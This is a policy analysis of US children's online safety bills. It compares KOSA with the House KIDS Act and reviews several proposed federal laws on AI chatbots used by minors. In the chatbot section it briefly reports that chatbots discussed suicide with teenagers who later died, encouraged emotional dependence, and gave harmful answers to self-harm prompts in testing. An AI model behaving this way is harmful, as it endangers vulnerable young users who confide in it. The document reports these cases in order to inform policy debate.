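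KOSA would also require platforms to let children and parents turn off infinite scrolling and autoplay, choose stricter privacy settings and opt out of algorithmic recommendations, as CT Mirror (2026) reports. Minors' accounts would start with protective settings. Users could report harms, and the platform would have to respond within 10 days, or 21 days if it had fewer than 10 million monthly users. The bill covers video games, messaging apps and streaming services as well as social media. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it.

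### From 91 votes to one objection

KOSA came closest to becoming law in July 2024, when the Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3. The House never voted on it, and the bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced it in 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) lists both Senate party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, among its sponsors.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved a revised version of KOSA by unanimous voice vote on 5 August 2026. Blackburn told the committee that 75 senators supported the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, withdrew his proposal to add a measure on advertising mental health services so that the committee could approve KOSA on its own.

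On 30 September Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, and the Senate then left Washington until after the midterm elections. Paul predicted that the duty of care would "inevitably lead" to the stifling of protected speech (Ibrahim, *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt*, 2026). He had made nearly the same speech in July 2024 (Congressional Record, *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024*, 2024). The sponsors have narrowed the duty of care over the years, so he seems to object to having such a duty at all, and more redrafting probably would not win him over.

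Paul's objection only partly explains why KOSA has stalled in the Senate, because it blocked just the quickest way to pass the bill. KOSA has more than the 60 supporters it needs to end debate, and one of its sponsors is Thune, who controls the schedule as majority leader. But a contested bill can take up days of floor time, and leaders have less reason to spend it on one that the House shows no sign of accepting.

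### The House package

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 measures into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and approved it in March 2026 without Democratic votes. Democrats complained that it would override too many state laws without setting a strong enough federal standard. In June the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed to changes that included privacy protections, a registry of data brokers and more freedom for states, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reported.

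The package's version of KOSA would replace the duty of care with a requirement that platforms have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address the shorter list of harms. By default, platforms would have to limit who can contact a minor, stop recommending the minor's profile to adults and restrict features that encourage compulsive use. Parents could see how long their child spends on a platform, limit that time and restrict purchases. Platforms could not conduct market research on users they know to be under 17, except to improve safety, privacy or transparency.

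The bill would also require an independent audit of each platform every year, with the first due within 18 months of enactment. The auditor would examine how the platform's safeguards and its system for handling reports work, and the FTC would receive the results. This could be one of the bill's more useful requirements, because several platforms already offer teenagers similar protections voluntarily, but the Congressional Research Service cites a study that found some of these features do not work as described.

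The KIDS Act's clearest age-check requirement is for sexual sites. It would apply where more than a third of a site's material is "harmful to minors", a category based on obscenity law but judged by what is suitable for children. Within a year of enactment, these sites would have to use technology to determine whether a visitor is more likely than not a minor, and keep minors away from the material. Asking visitors to tick a box saying they are adults would not be enough. Sites could choose their own method, would not have to demand government identification, and could keep visitors' data only as long as strictly necessary. The Supreme Court has upheld a similar Texas law. Because of the one-third threshold, a large social network could host a great deal of pornography without having to check anyone's age under this rule.

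The Senate has not settled on its own version of this measure. The Commerce Committee could not advance it on 5 August for lack of a quorum after a 15 to 13 vote, according to *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026).

The KIDS Act would also regulate data brokers, companies that sell personal information they did not collect directly from the person it describes. Brokers that knowingly sell minors' data would have to join a public FTC registry, describe the kinds of data they sell and disclose certain past security breaches. The annual fee would be at least $22,500, according to Rep. Brett Guthrie's *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act Section-by-Section*. Parents could use the registry to see which companies sell minors' data, but registration would not stop the sales. A broker would have to register only if it knew the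 data came from minors or willfully disregarded that fact, so one that never recorded ages might avoid the registry.

The Democrats' main gain was in how the bill treats state law. The KIDS Act would override a state law only where the two conflict, and states could give minors greater protection. It would also preserve state contract, tort and product liability law, which families already use to sue platforms. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) gives examples from video games. The federal limits would probably override a state law that barred platforms from limiting users' purchases, while a state law that gave parents further controls could probably remain in force. Pallone told the House that states could even enact their own duty of care.

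On 29 June the House passed the package by 267 votes to 117 under suspension of the rules, which requires two-thirds of those voting. That was 11 votes more than the 256 needed, and the package would have failed if another 17 opponents had voted. The Take It Down Act passed under the same procedure with two votes against.

Suspension also bars floor amendments, so members who wanted a duty of care had to accept the package without one or oppose it. Only one of Connecticut's five representatives, Jim Himes, voted for it, and the state's attorney general opposes the House version of KOSA. The 117 votes against probably came from both members who thought the bill too weak and members who thought it threatened free speech.

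### Where the two bills differ

| Issue | Senate's KOSA | House's KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable care in designing features | Reasonable policies and procedures |
| Mental health harms | Eating disorders, suicidal behavior, some depression and anxiety | None on the list |
| Services covered | Social media, games, messaging and streaming | Mainly platforms for user content, with separate rules for games and chatbots |
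| Knowledge of a user's age | Actual knowledge, or knowledge "fairly implied" by the circumstances | Mostly "know or should have known" |
| State law | States can pass and enforce their own laws | Overrides only conflicting laws and preserves stronger protections |
| Enforcement | FTC and state attorneys general | FTC and state attorneys general |

The duty of care matters most when a child is harmed by something missing from the House's list. A 15-year-old girl might watch a few dieting videos, and the app's recommendation system might then fill her feed with more extreme ones. If she developed an eating disorder, the FTC could argue under KOSA that the company should have foreseen the danger and designed the system differently, perhaps by limiting how many such videos it showed minors in a row. Under the KIDS Act, she could have opted out of personalized recommendations and her parents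 could have limited her time on the app. But the company would not have needed a policy on eating disorders, so the FTC could not bring a case against it for lacking one.

Both bills would apply if a dealer had used the app to sell her a counterfeit pill. Under the House's KIDS Act, an enforcer would ask whether the company had and followed reasonable policies against drug sales. Under the Senate's KOSA, the enforcer could also ask whether a particular feature had made it too easy for the dealer to reach her. A company with sensible policies but a carelessly designed feature might comply with the main duty in the House bill and violate the one in the Senate bill.

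The girl may have claimed to be 19 when she joined. If the law required actual knowledge of her age, the company would have few obligations toward her unless it had learned her real age. A "willful disregard" standard, which the KIDS Act uses for market research and data brokers, would also cover a company that thought she was probably a minor and deliberately avoided finding out. Most of the KIDS Act uses the broader "should have known" standard, which could cover the company if a reasonably diligent one would have noticed her posts about tenth-grade homework.

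A judge might reach much the same result under KOSA's "fairly implied" wording, and the FTC would issue guidance to help companies interpret it. The House bill therefore seems at least as demanding on this point. Critics exaggerate when they call the House bill "toothless," though they are right that it leaves out the duty of care.

### Privacy, app stores and a minimum age

The Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA 2.0) would update a 1998 law that requires a parent's consent before companies collect personal data from children under 13. The version in the KIDS Act would ban advertising that uses a minor's personal data to target them, limit what data companies collect and how long they keep it, and let teenagers have their data corrected or deleted. Parents would consent for children under 14, and older teenagers for themselves. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sought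 unanimous consent for the Senate's version, as the Congressional Record shows, and the Senate had approved it by March 2026. Both chambers have therefore passed a form of COPPA 2.0, so it is probably the closest of these measures to agreement. But the House passed its version only as part of the KIDS Act, which ties it to the argument over the duty of care. The package's age limits are also inconsistent, so a 17-year-old would get the advertising ban but not the default safeguards on social media.

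Two House bills would make app stores responsible for age checks. The Parents Over Platforms Act would require the stores to send apps an "age signal" for each user and let parents block downloads. The House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade's *Majority Memorandum* (2025) lists its sponsors as Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican. The subcommittee advanced the bill in December 2025, but committee leaders left it out of the KIDS Act. The rival App Store Accountability Act, which would require stores to keep children away from age-restricted material, cleared the full committee on party lines in March, according to The Washington Times (2026). An age signal would make the "should have known" standard much easier to apply, because a company whose app had received one could hardly claim not to know the user's age. Users would also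 not have to prove their age to each app separately. However, the signal would give Apple and Google more control over age information and would do little about services that children reach through a web browser.

Houchin has also proposed banning social media accounts for children under 16, as Australia has done. On 1 September her subcommittee approved a much weaker version, after she replaced the ban with a requirement that platforms get parental consent before processing the data of users under 16. She said she wanted to "legislate where consensus exists", according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). Even this version had little consensus behind it. Pallone objected that parents who closed a child's account could download everything in it, including private conversations, which could endanger a gay teenager in a hostile home. Other Democrats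 feared that the bill would lead to widespread checks of identity documents or faces. Later that month, Houchin and Auchincloss introduced a new under-16 ban, which Houchin hoped to include in a final package after the elections, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

### The case for a duty of care

Many of KOSA's most committed supporters are parents whose children died. Deb Schmill's daughter Becca died of fentanyl poisoning after using a social media platform to get drugs, according to The Verge, and Schmill did not accept House leaders' reasons for removing the duty of care. At the August committee meeting, parents held up pictures of their children. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, described young people in her state who had died after buying pills from dealers on Snapchat.

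These deaths support only part of the Senate's position, because drug sales are also on the House's list. They are a reason to prefer KOSA only if a duty to design features carefully would prevent more deaths than a duty to have reasonable policies. That is plausible, since a company can write a good policy without changing the feature that dealers use, but it is hard to prove before either bill becomes law. Families who blame a platform for a suicide or an eating disorder have a more direct objection to the House bill, which does not name those harms.

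The sponsors also argue that companies will not redesign profitable products voluntarily. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026) says that technology companies treat children as "profit centers". Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* quotes Blumenthal as saying that "KOSA without a duty of care isn't KOSA".

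Meta's proposed settlement with 47 states in August is some evidence that legal pressure can change a product. The company agreed to pay up to $18 billion over claims that its services harmed young users. It would limit teenagers to two hours a day across its platforms by default, restrict most of Facebook and Instagram between midnight and 6 a.m., and offer a feed without personalized recommendations. A federal court still had to approve the terms, according to Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026).

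The settlement also weakens the claim that only a new federal duty can achieve such changes, because the states obtained these terms without KOSA. Blackburn and Blumenthal replied that the settlement binds only one company and children need protection on every platform. Meta also has an interest in wider rules, because about $5.3 billion of its payment depends on TikTok, Snap and YouTube limiting teenagers' use and reaching their own settlements.

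Some supporters of KOSA go further and say the House bill would help companies escape lawsuits. According to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), Cantwell said it would let companies get cases thrown out like the ones they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. The bill's text gives her argument little support, because it expressly preserves state tort and product liability law. A company might still tell a jury that it had done everything Congress required, which might persuade some jurors but would not make the company immune from liability.

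Children's advocates are divided over the House's approach. A group of 15 children's and medical organizations endorsed the KIDS Act before the vote. Josh Golin, who directs the campaign group Fairplay, called for the strongest possible version of KOSA but said that the chambers "agree far more than they disagree".

### The case against it

Critics mainly fear that platforms would respond to a duty of care by suppressing lawful speech. A company that might have to defend its recommendations in court could hide anything about eating disorders or suicide from teenagers, including advice on recovery. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that KOSA would let the government treat protected speech as dangerous and make platforms prevent harm from it. Some LGBTQ+ advocates also fear that vulnerable children would lose access to support, although others dropped their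 opposition after an earlier revision.

Blumenthal replies that KOSA regulates design and is "content neutral", so enforcers could not sue over a post's content. This argument works well for features such as infinite scrolling and late-night notifications, which keep children online whatever the posts are about, so a regulator can criticize them without judging anyone's speech. It works less well for recommendation systems, because they exist to select content. In the dieting example, the FTC would be complaining that the system had chosen too many videos with a particular message. A duty of care limited to compulsive use would be easier to defend on free-speech grounds, but it would leave out much of what parents want.

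EFF, which also opposed the Take It Down Act's removal duty, objects to both chambers' bills. Its main practical concern is age verification. Each bill states that it does not require platforms to verify ages. But Joe Mullin of EFF argues that platforms will need to know which users are teenagers to avoid liability, and will turn to driver's licences, passports or facial scans (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026).

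Mullin's prediction is reasonable, but a platform could instead give every user the protective settings, so that it would not need to know who was a child. That could work for hiding a user's location or turning off autoplay, although platforms that make money by keeping people watching would be reluctant to turn off autoplay for everyone. This approach could not work for parental controls, because adults would not accept limits set by their parents.

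The technology industry opposes both bills, but opposes the House's less strongly. NetChoice called the House deal "a real effort to improve upon" the Senate's approach, but argued that it still treats lawful speech as harmful. An industry source told Roll Call that companies are more familiar with a standard of "reasonable" policies and that a duty of care is less tested. KOSA also requires only reasonable care, so the two standards differ less than this suggests. The more important difference is that KOSA applies its standard to the product itself rather than to a company's policies.

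House leaders give a legal reason for dropping the duty of care. Guthrie argued at a hearing that a law struck down by the courts protects nobody, and Gus Bilirakis, who sponsored the House version of KOSA, asked critics not to mistake the bill's durability for weakness. Blumenthal and Cantwell instead blame industry pressure, according to *Democratic Senators Oppose 'Weak' House Kids Online Safety Act* (Casper, 2026). The industry prefers the House bill, which is consistent with either explanation. The leaders' legal concern has some basis, since courts have blocked similar state laws.

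The House leaders' argument has two weaknesses. First, removing the duty of care did not satisfy free-speech groups. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said the House bill would still give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet", and EFF's McKinney (2026), in *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, urged the Senate to reject it. Second, the KIDS Act has a severability clause, which is meant to keep the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. Congress could add a duty of care and, if a court struck it down, children would probably still have the default settings and parental tools. House leaders could answer that a lawsuit might delay those protections too, but that objection is weaker than Guthrie's.

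### Where the bills stood in December

In October, members of both chambers still called the duty of care a red line. Houchin said she knew of no negotiations on her proposed age limit during the election recess, although House committee staff had met their Senate counterparts on several subjects. By early December, Congress had enacted neither bill.

KOSA still needed to pass the Senate and then win House approval. The KIDS Act needed 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster (EDUCAUSE Review, *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*, 2026), and KOSA's lead sponsors had called the bill "dead on arrival" there. The White House's attempt to combine KOSA with limits on state AI laws gave members another reason to disagree.

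The dispute does not follow party lines, so Democratic control of both chambers from January may not end it. Cantwell and Pallone are the senior Democrats on the two committees that would have to write a compromise. Cantwell wants a duty of care, but Pallone negotiated the House package without one and defended that package as "a floor, not the ceiling".

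## What would Congress require of AI chatbots that children use?

The KIDS Act's chatbot title is one of at least six federal proposals to regulate chatbots that children use. Their sponsors disagree about whether a teenager should be able to confide in a chatbot and, if so, who should supervise the conversation. None had become law by early December 2026.

### How the subject reached Congress

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died in April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork. Most of the drafting problems in the bills come from cases like Raine's, which involve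 a general-purpose assistant rather than a service built for role-play.

Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Raine said that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with his son, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *After Teen Suicides, States Are Racing to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026). Five days before the hearing, the FTC had ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Such orders gather information and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

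The lawsuits have not resolved whether a chatbot can legally be the cause of a suicide. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury heard her case. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death in a court filing in November 2025. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reports that Florida has since become the first state to sue OpenAI, partly over claims that a gunman at Florida State University sought advice from ChatGPT.

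Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025 and announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said it would not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18. One argument for rules that apply before anyone is hurt is that bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with claims may recover only part of what they are owed.

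### Evidence on use and harm

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot, but estimates of how many rely on one emotionally depend on the question asked. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families about media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. PYMNTS reports that 72 percent had used AI companions and a third used chatbots for social interaction or emotional support. The survey counted a general assistant as a companion if a teenager used it for personal conversations. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers that autumn and found that 64 percent used chatbots and 12 percent had turned to one for emotional support or advice. The results are compatible because Common Sense Media's "social interaction" category also included role-play and practising conversations.

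Even the lower figure would mean more than two million teenagers. Neither survey shows how many of them came to harm. Chat logs in a lawsuit can be strong evidence that a product failed in a particular conversation, but a handful of deaths can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate among millions of users.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users, that was more than a million people a week, so a company of this size should expect such conversations constantly. OpenAI did not separate out minors, and the estimate does not measure whether the conversations helped or hurt.

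Experiments have mostly involved adults. Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults for four weeks in 2025 and randomly assigned them to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more.

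Ryan McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025. About 13 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93 percent of those said the advice was helpful. However, people can find bad advice helpful, and a survey can't include anyone who has died.

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT with prompts on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and judged 53 percent of 1,200 responses harmful. OpenAI has since replaced the models several times, so the percentage is out of date. The evidence as a whole supports a duty to handle dangerous conversations safely more strongly than it supports a ban, because the failures are documented and nobody has measured what teenagers would gain or lose if they could no longer use companion chatbots.

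### A ban on companions

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. It defines a chatbot as a service that accepts open-ended input and gives adaptive answers that its maker has not fully scripted. A chatbot is an "AI companion" if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meets one of two further conditions. The first is that it shows lasting affection for the user or engages with the user's "emotional disclosures". The second is that it keeps a persistent persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

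Anyone using an AI companion would need an account. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved they were adults. A company could check a government identity document, or rely on age information from a bank, app store or operating system that had already checked one. It could also use another commercially reasonable method, but a typed birth date would not be enough. A parent could not give permission for a child instead.

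Every public chatbot would have to disclose at the start of a conversation that it was not human, and none could present itself as a therapist, doctor or other licensed professional. The bill would also create two crimes, punishable by fines of up to $250,000 per offense. One covers releasing a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexual conduct or erotically describes such conduct to them. The other covers chatbots that solicit or coerce minors into suicide, self-injury or imminent violence. A company whose own tests had revealed such behavior would struggle to deny that it knew. Unless prosecutors also treated a failure to test as reckless, companies would therefore have an incentive not to test.

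The US attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each violation of the ban or the age-check and disclosure rules. State attorneys general could seek only court orders to stop violations. The FTC, which would enforce most of the other proposals, would have no role.

The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the bill before approving it. The original text, which the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) still shows with deletion marks, required age checks for all chatbots, including ones used only for homework or recipes. It also made it a crime to release a chatbot that posed "a risk" of soliciting minors sexually. The committee limited the age checks to companion chatbots and required more than a risk for the crime, but it raised the maximum fine from $100,000.

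The committee voted unanimously for the bill on 30 April. Koch (2026), in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, attributes the unanimity to testimony from families who said chatbots had pushed their children to self-harm. Ted Cruz voted for the bill days after introducing a rival, according to the Miami Herald. In June the bill was still waiting for a vote by the full Senate.

### Warnings and reminders

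The House took a much lighter approach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), the package that passed on 29 June, defines a chatbot as an AI system marketed to consumers that converses in natural language and generates or selects content in response. It has no separate category for companion chatbots, so a homework helper and a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner would follow the same rules.

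Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) reports that the March version of those rules would require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI system, advise children to take a break after three hours of continuous chatting, and never pose as a licensed professional. The version that passed also requires chatbots to share mental health resources, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law firm Pillsbury lists the chatbot measure, the SAFE Bots Act, among the parts kept in the bipartisan negotiations. The package would also commission a study of chatbots and minors' mental health.

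These duties would cost companies little and, apart from the policies on harmful topics, would not require them to change how their chatbots treat a lonely child. A teenager who talked to a companion chatbot for two hours every night would never see the three-hour reminder. Telling her that it isn't human may also do little, since most people who confide in a chatbot presumably already know that.

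### Control by parents

The Senate Commerce Committee approved two chatbot bills on 5 August, along with a measure on toys that contain AI. The better known of the two bills is the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), which Cruz introduced in April with Republican John Curtis of Utah and Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Adam Schiff of California. It covers services whose "primary function" is to provide a chatbot for open-ended conversation. As introduced, it excludes customer service, technical assistance, tools for analysing source material, and most educational products.

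A child under 13 could use such a service only through a family account. A teenager would need a parent's consent to open an account, and the parent could choose to make it a family account. Parents with family accounts could set time limits, turn off notifications and rewards, and read a full record of the child's conversations. These settings would all start at their most protective level and stay there for a teenager without a family account. Companies would have to close existing accounts they knew belonged to minors without the required permission, and delete the data.

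The CHATBOT Act would not require companies to verify ages. Its duties apply only if the company knows a user's age or the circumstances fairly imply it. The Senate Commerce Committee amended the bill before approving it. The committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* says that companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to prevent chatbots from giving minors obscene content or "materially assisting suicide", duties that the April text lacked. The National Science Foundation would study chatbots' effects on children's mental health and relationships, according to the committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026).

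The other bill, Senator Ed Markey's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), covers any adaptive chatbot that simulates interpersonal interaction and focuses on features that could make minors dependent. If a company knew a user was under 18, its chatbot could not send them notifications, reward frequent use, start conversations or imitate a person typing. The company could not advertise to them through the chatbot, build a profile of their personality or use their data to train a model. *Addictive Design Act Section by Section*, from Rep. Balint's office, describes a House proposal aimed at similar features, including avatars and conversations of more than two hours.

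Markey's most unusual provision limits a chatbot's memory. A chatbot could use what a minor had told it only within the current session, which would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after the session began, whichever came first. Under the committee's substitute text, a parent could extend this to at most 30 days, although Broadband Breakfast calls 30 days the default. Markey defeated an attempt to remove that cap, which he said prevents "effectively having a permanent memory for minors".

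### Safety duties for every chatbot

Curtis and Schiff, who cosponsor the CHATBOT Act, also wrote the Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026). The bill would require companies to estimate users' ages and treat every user as a child unless they had verified that the user was an adult. Its definition of a chatbot, which resembles the GUARD Act's, excludes customer service and internal business tools and is to be interpreted broadly.

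A company would have to assess the risks to children before release, before any major update and every year. It would need a plan for conversations that suggest a user might hurt herself, which would include referring her to outside help and, in an emergency, alerting a parent with a linked account. Chatbots could not tell a child to keep secrets from her parents, discourage her from taking breaks, or produce output designed to make them her main source of emotional support. They would have to repeat every 30 minutes that they are AI. Independent auditors would check compliance each year, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

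Senators Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, propose different standards for educational, companion and health chatbots in their CHAT Act 2.0. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that the bill would require age verification, parental controls, usage limits and an alert to parents if a minor expressed suicidal thoughts. Companion chatbots could not engage minors in romantic or emotionally manipulative conversations, and AI could not offer minors crisis counselling. The bill would require considerably more of companies than the U.S. Senate's earlier *CHAT Act* (2025), which relied partly on an hourly pop-up and contact details for a suicide prevention line.

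| Bill | Main approach | Enforcer | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban on companions for minors | US attorney general, up to $250,000 per violation; states can seek court orders | Approved by Senate Judiciary Committee, 30 April |
| KIDS Act, chatbot title | Disclosure and reminders | FTC and state attorneys general | Passed the House, 29 June |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental consent and family accounts | FTC, with penalties for breaking an FTC rule; states can also seek damages | Approved by Senate Commerce Committee, 5 August |
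| Youth AI Privacy Act | Limits on memory, data use and engagement features | Same as the CHATBOT Act | Approved by Senate Commerce Committee, 5 August |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Risk assessments, crisis plans and audits | FTC would oversee age checks and crisis plans | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, June |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Separate standards by type of chatbot | FTC and state attorneys general | Introduced, July |

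### A homework assistant that becomes a confidant

Suppose a 15-year-old opens an account with a general-purpose assistant in September to get help with chemistry. By November she is telling it every evening that she has no friends, and it replies warmly and asks how her day went, even though the company never designed it as a companion.

Under the GUARD Act she could use it freely in September, because a chatbot that explains chemistry is not a companion. By November it arguably is one, since it simulates emotional interaction and responds to her emotional disclosures. The original test was whether a chatbot was "designed" for companionship, which the company could have denied. The committee's wording depends on how the chatbot behaves, so the narrower bill may cover more products in this respect.

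If the assistant counted as a companion, the company would have to check every user's age and bar her from using it, apparently even for chemistry help. The company could instead offer minors a version that refused to discuss feelings. That might prevent dependence, but it could also turn her away when she most needed to be directed to help. A sensible company would probably include a crisis line in the refusal, though the GUARD Act does not require one.

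The House's KIDS Act would cover a minor from the first question she asks an AI assistant, even if that question is about chemistry. The assistant could still act as her confidant, but it would have to disclose that it is an AI system and share mental health resources. The package generally defines a minor as someone under 17, so 17-year-olds might get none of these protections.

The CHATBOT Act would require a company to get parents' consent before a teenager opened an account, and her questions about tenth-grade chemistry could be enough to imply her age. With a family account, her parents could discover how unhappy she was and act on it. But she might be unhappy because of them, and a teenager who knows that her parents can read everything may stop writing about it or move to a service that hasn't inferred her age. She could also use an assistant without an account, because the April text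 requires consent for teenagers only when they create one.

Under Markey's bill, a chatbot would have forgotten by Tuesday evening what a child told it on Monday evening if she had gone 12 hours in between without writing to it. This would make the chatbot a poorer substitute for a friend, but also a worse tutor, and it could miss a warning sign that only becomes clear over several days. The company could process her messages to address an identified risk of harm, but the separate limit on what information the chatbot may use in its replies has no such exception.

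The SAFE KIDS Act most directly addresses what has gone wrong in her case. The company would have had to consider this kind of reliance in its risk assessment, and it could not knowingly or recklessly offer her a chatbot whose output was designed to make her depend on it. Kindness alone would probably not break that rule, so enforcers would have to determine from thousands of messages whether the output was designed to create dependence. The CHAT Act 2.0 would raise a different difficulty, because the same assistant could count as educational at 7 p.m., a companion at 8 and a health chatbot at 9.

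The GUARD and CHATBOT Acts could coexist, which may explain Cruz's vote for both. Together, they would bar minors from companion chatbots and let them use other chatbots under their parents' supervision. But this compromise would require telling the two kinds apart, which is hard to do, as the example of the 15-year-old's assistant shows.

### Critics and supporters

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Alex Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation accepts that recent suicides show a need for rules, but argues that lawmakers are copying failed ideas from social media, including age checks for all users, bans and time limits. Ambrose proposes instead that operating systems offer a "child flag" that parents could switch on once per device, so that apps could identify underage users without collecting more data. Ambrose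 also wants companies to offer better parental controls and lawmakers to set specific rules for conversations about suicide.

The flag is a good answer to the privacy problem, but it would protect only children whose parents switched it on. Children with inattentive parents may be the most likely to confide in a chatbot, and rules on suicidal conversations would help them only if the rules applied to all users or the company had another way to recognize a child.

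EFF's Joe Mullin told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the GUARD Act's definitions are unclear, because ordinary assistants increasingly have personas and respond to emotion. He also expects adults to face "mandatory, invasive age checks" and developers to over-restrict their products to avoid the penalties. The homework example supports his point about the definitions. Unclear definitions also make broad age checks likely, because a company unsure whether its assistant counts as a companion would be safest checking every user's age.

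The privacy case against the CHATBOT Act is weaker because the bill expressly does not require age verification. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* warns that the bill would still make platforms collect more sensitive data. Companies would have to contact a parent and obtain proof of that parent's consent, so they would learn more about a family than they do now. Constitutional objections apply to several of the bills, especially the GUARD Act's ban.

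Child-safety advocates disagree about how much access teenagers should have. Common Sense Media has recommended that nobody under 18 use AI companions, which is close to Hawley's position. The American Federation of Teachers, the American Counseling Association and Encode support the CHATBOT Act, which would let teenagers use AI companions with a parent's consent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and more than a dozen allies endorsed Markey's bill. A privacy group can consistently support that bill and oppose age checks, because limiting a chatbot's memory reduces the data companies hold about children, while checking identity documents increases it.

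### State laws and requests for exemptions

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, and New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, both require operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. New York requires operators to remind users of all ages at least every three hours that the companion is not human. California requires reminders every three hours, with advice to take a break, for users known to be minors, and measures to keep sexually explicit material from them. Californians injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while in New York only the attorney general can sue, for penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Neither law bans teenagers from using companions. In July, California legislators were considering a bill with stronger protections for children, which the state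 senate had passed 39 to 0, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119* (2026).

Companies have tried to influence this legislation as well as oppose it. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. In Congress, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed both of the Commerce Committee's chatbot bills, arguing that parents should use existing tools to guide children's online habits. This objection is stronger against Markey's design rules than against the CHATBOT Act, which mostly gives parents more tools.

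A few words in the federal bills can determine which chatbots are exempt. The CHATBOT Act's "primary function" test clearly covers ChatGPT and Character.AI. It may not cover Meta's assistant inside Instagram, Snapchat's My AI or Grok on X, because each is a feature of a service that mainly does something else. A 13-year-old with a social media account doesn't have to look for these chatbots, so the test could leave out some of the ones children encounter most easily. The exclusion for tools that analyse source material could also cover products such as Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents a user uploads. There is a reasonable case for that exclusion, though who asked for it is not clear from the text.

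The GUARD Act exempts a chatbot only if it both gives limited, contextual replies and cannot discuss anything outside a narrow purpose. The SAFE KIDS Act uses nearly the same wording but joins the two conditions with "or", so meeting either would be enough. A company could build a cartoon character that talks to children for hours, but only about its own imaginary world, and argue that the SAFE KIDS Act does not apply.

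## Which of these laws would survive a free-speech challenge?

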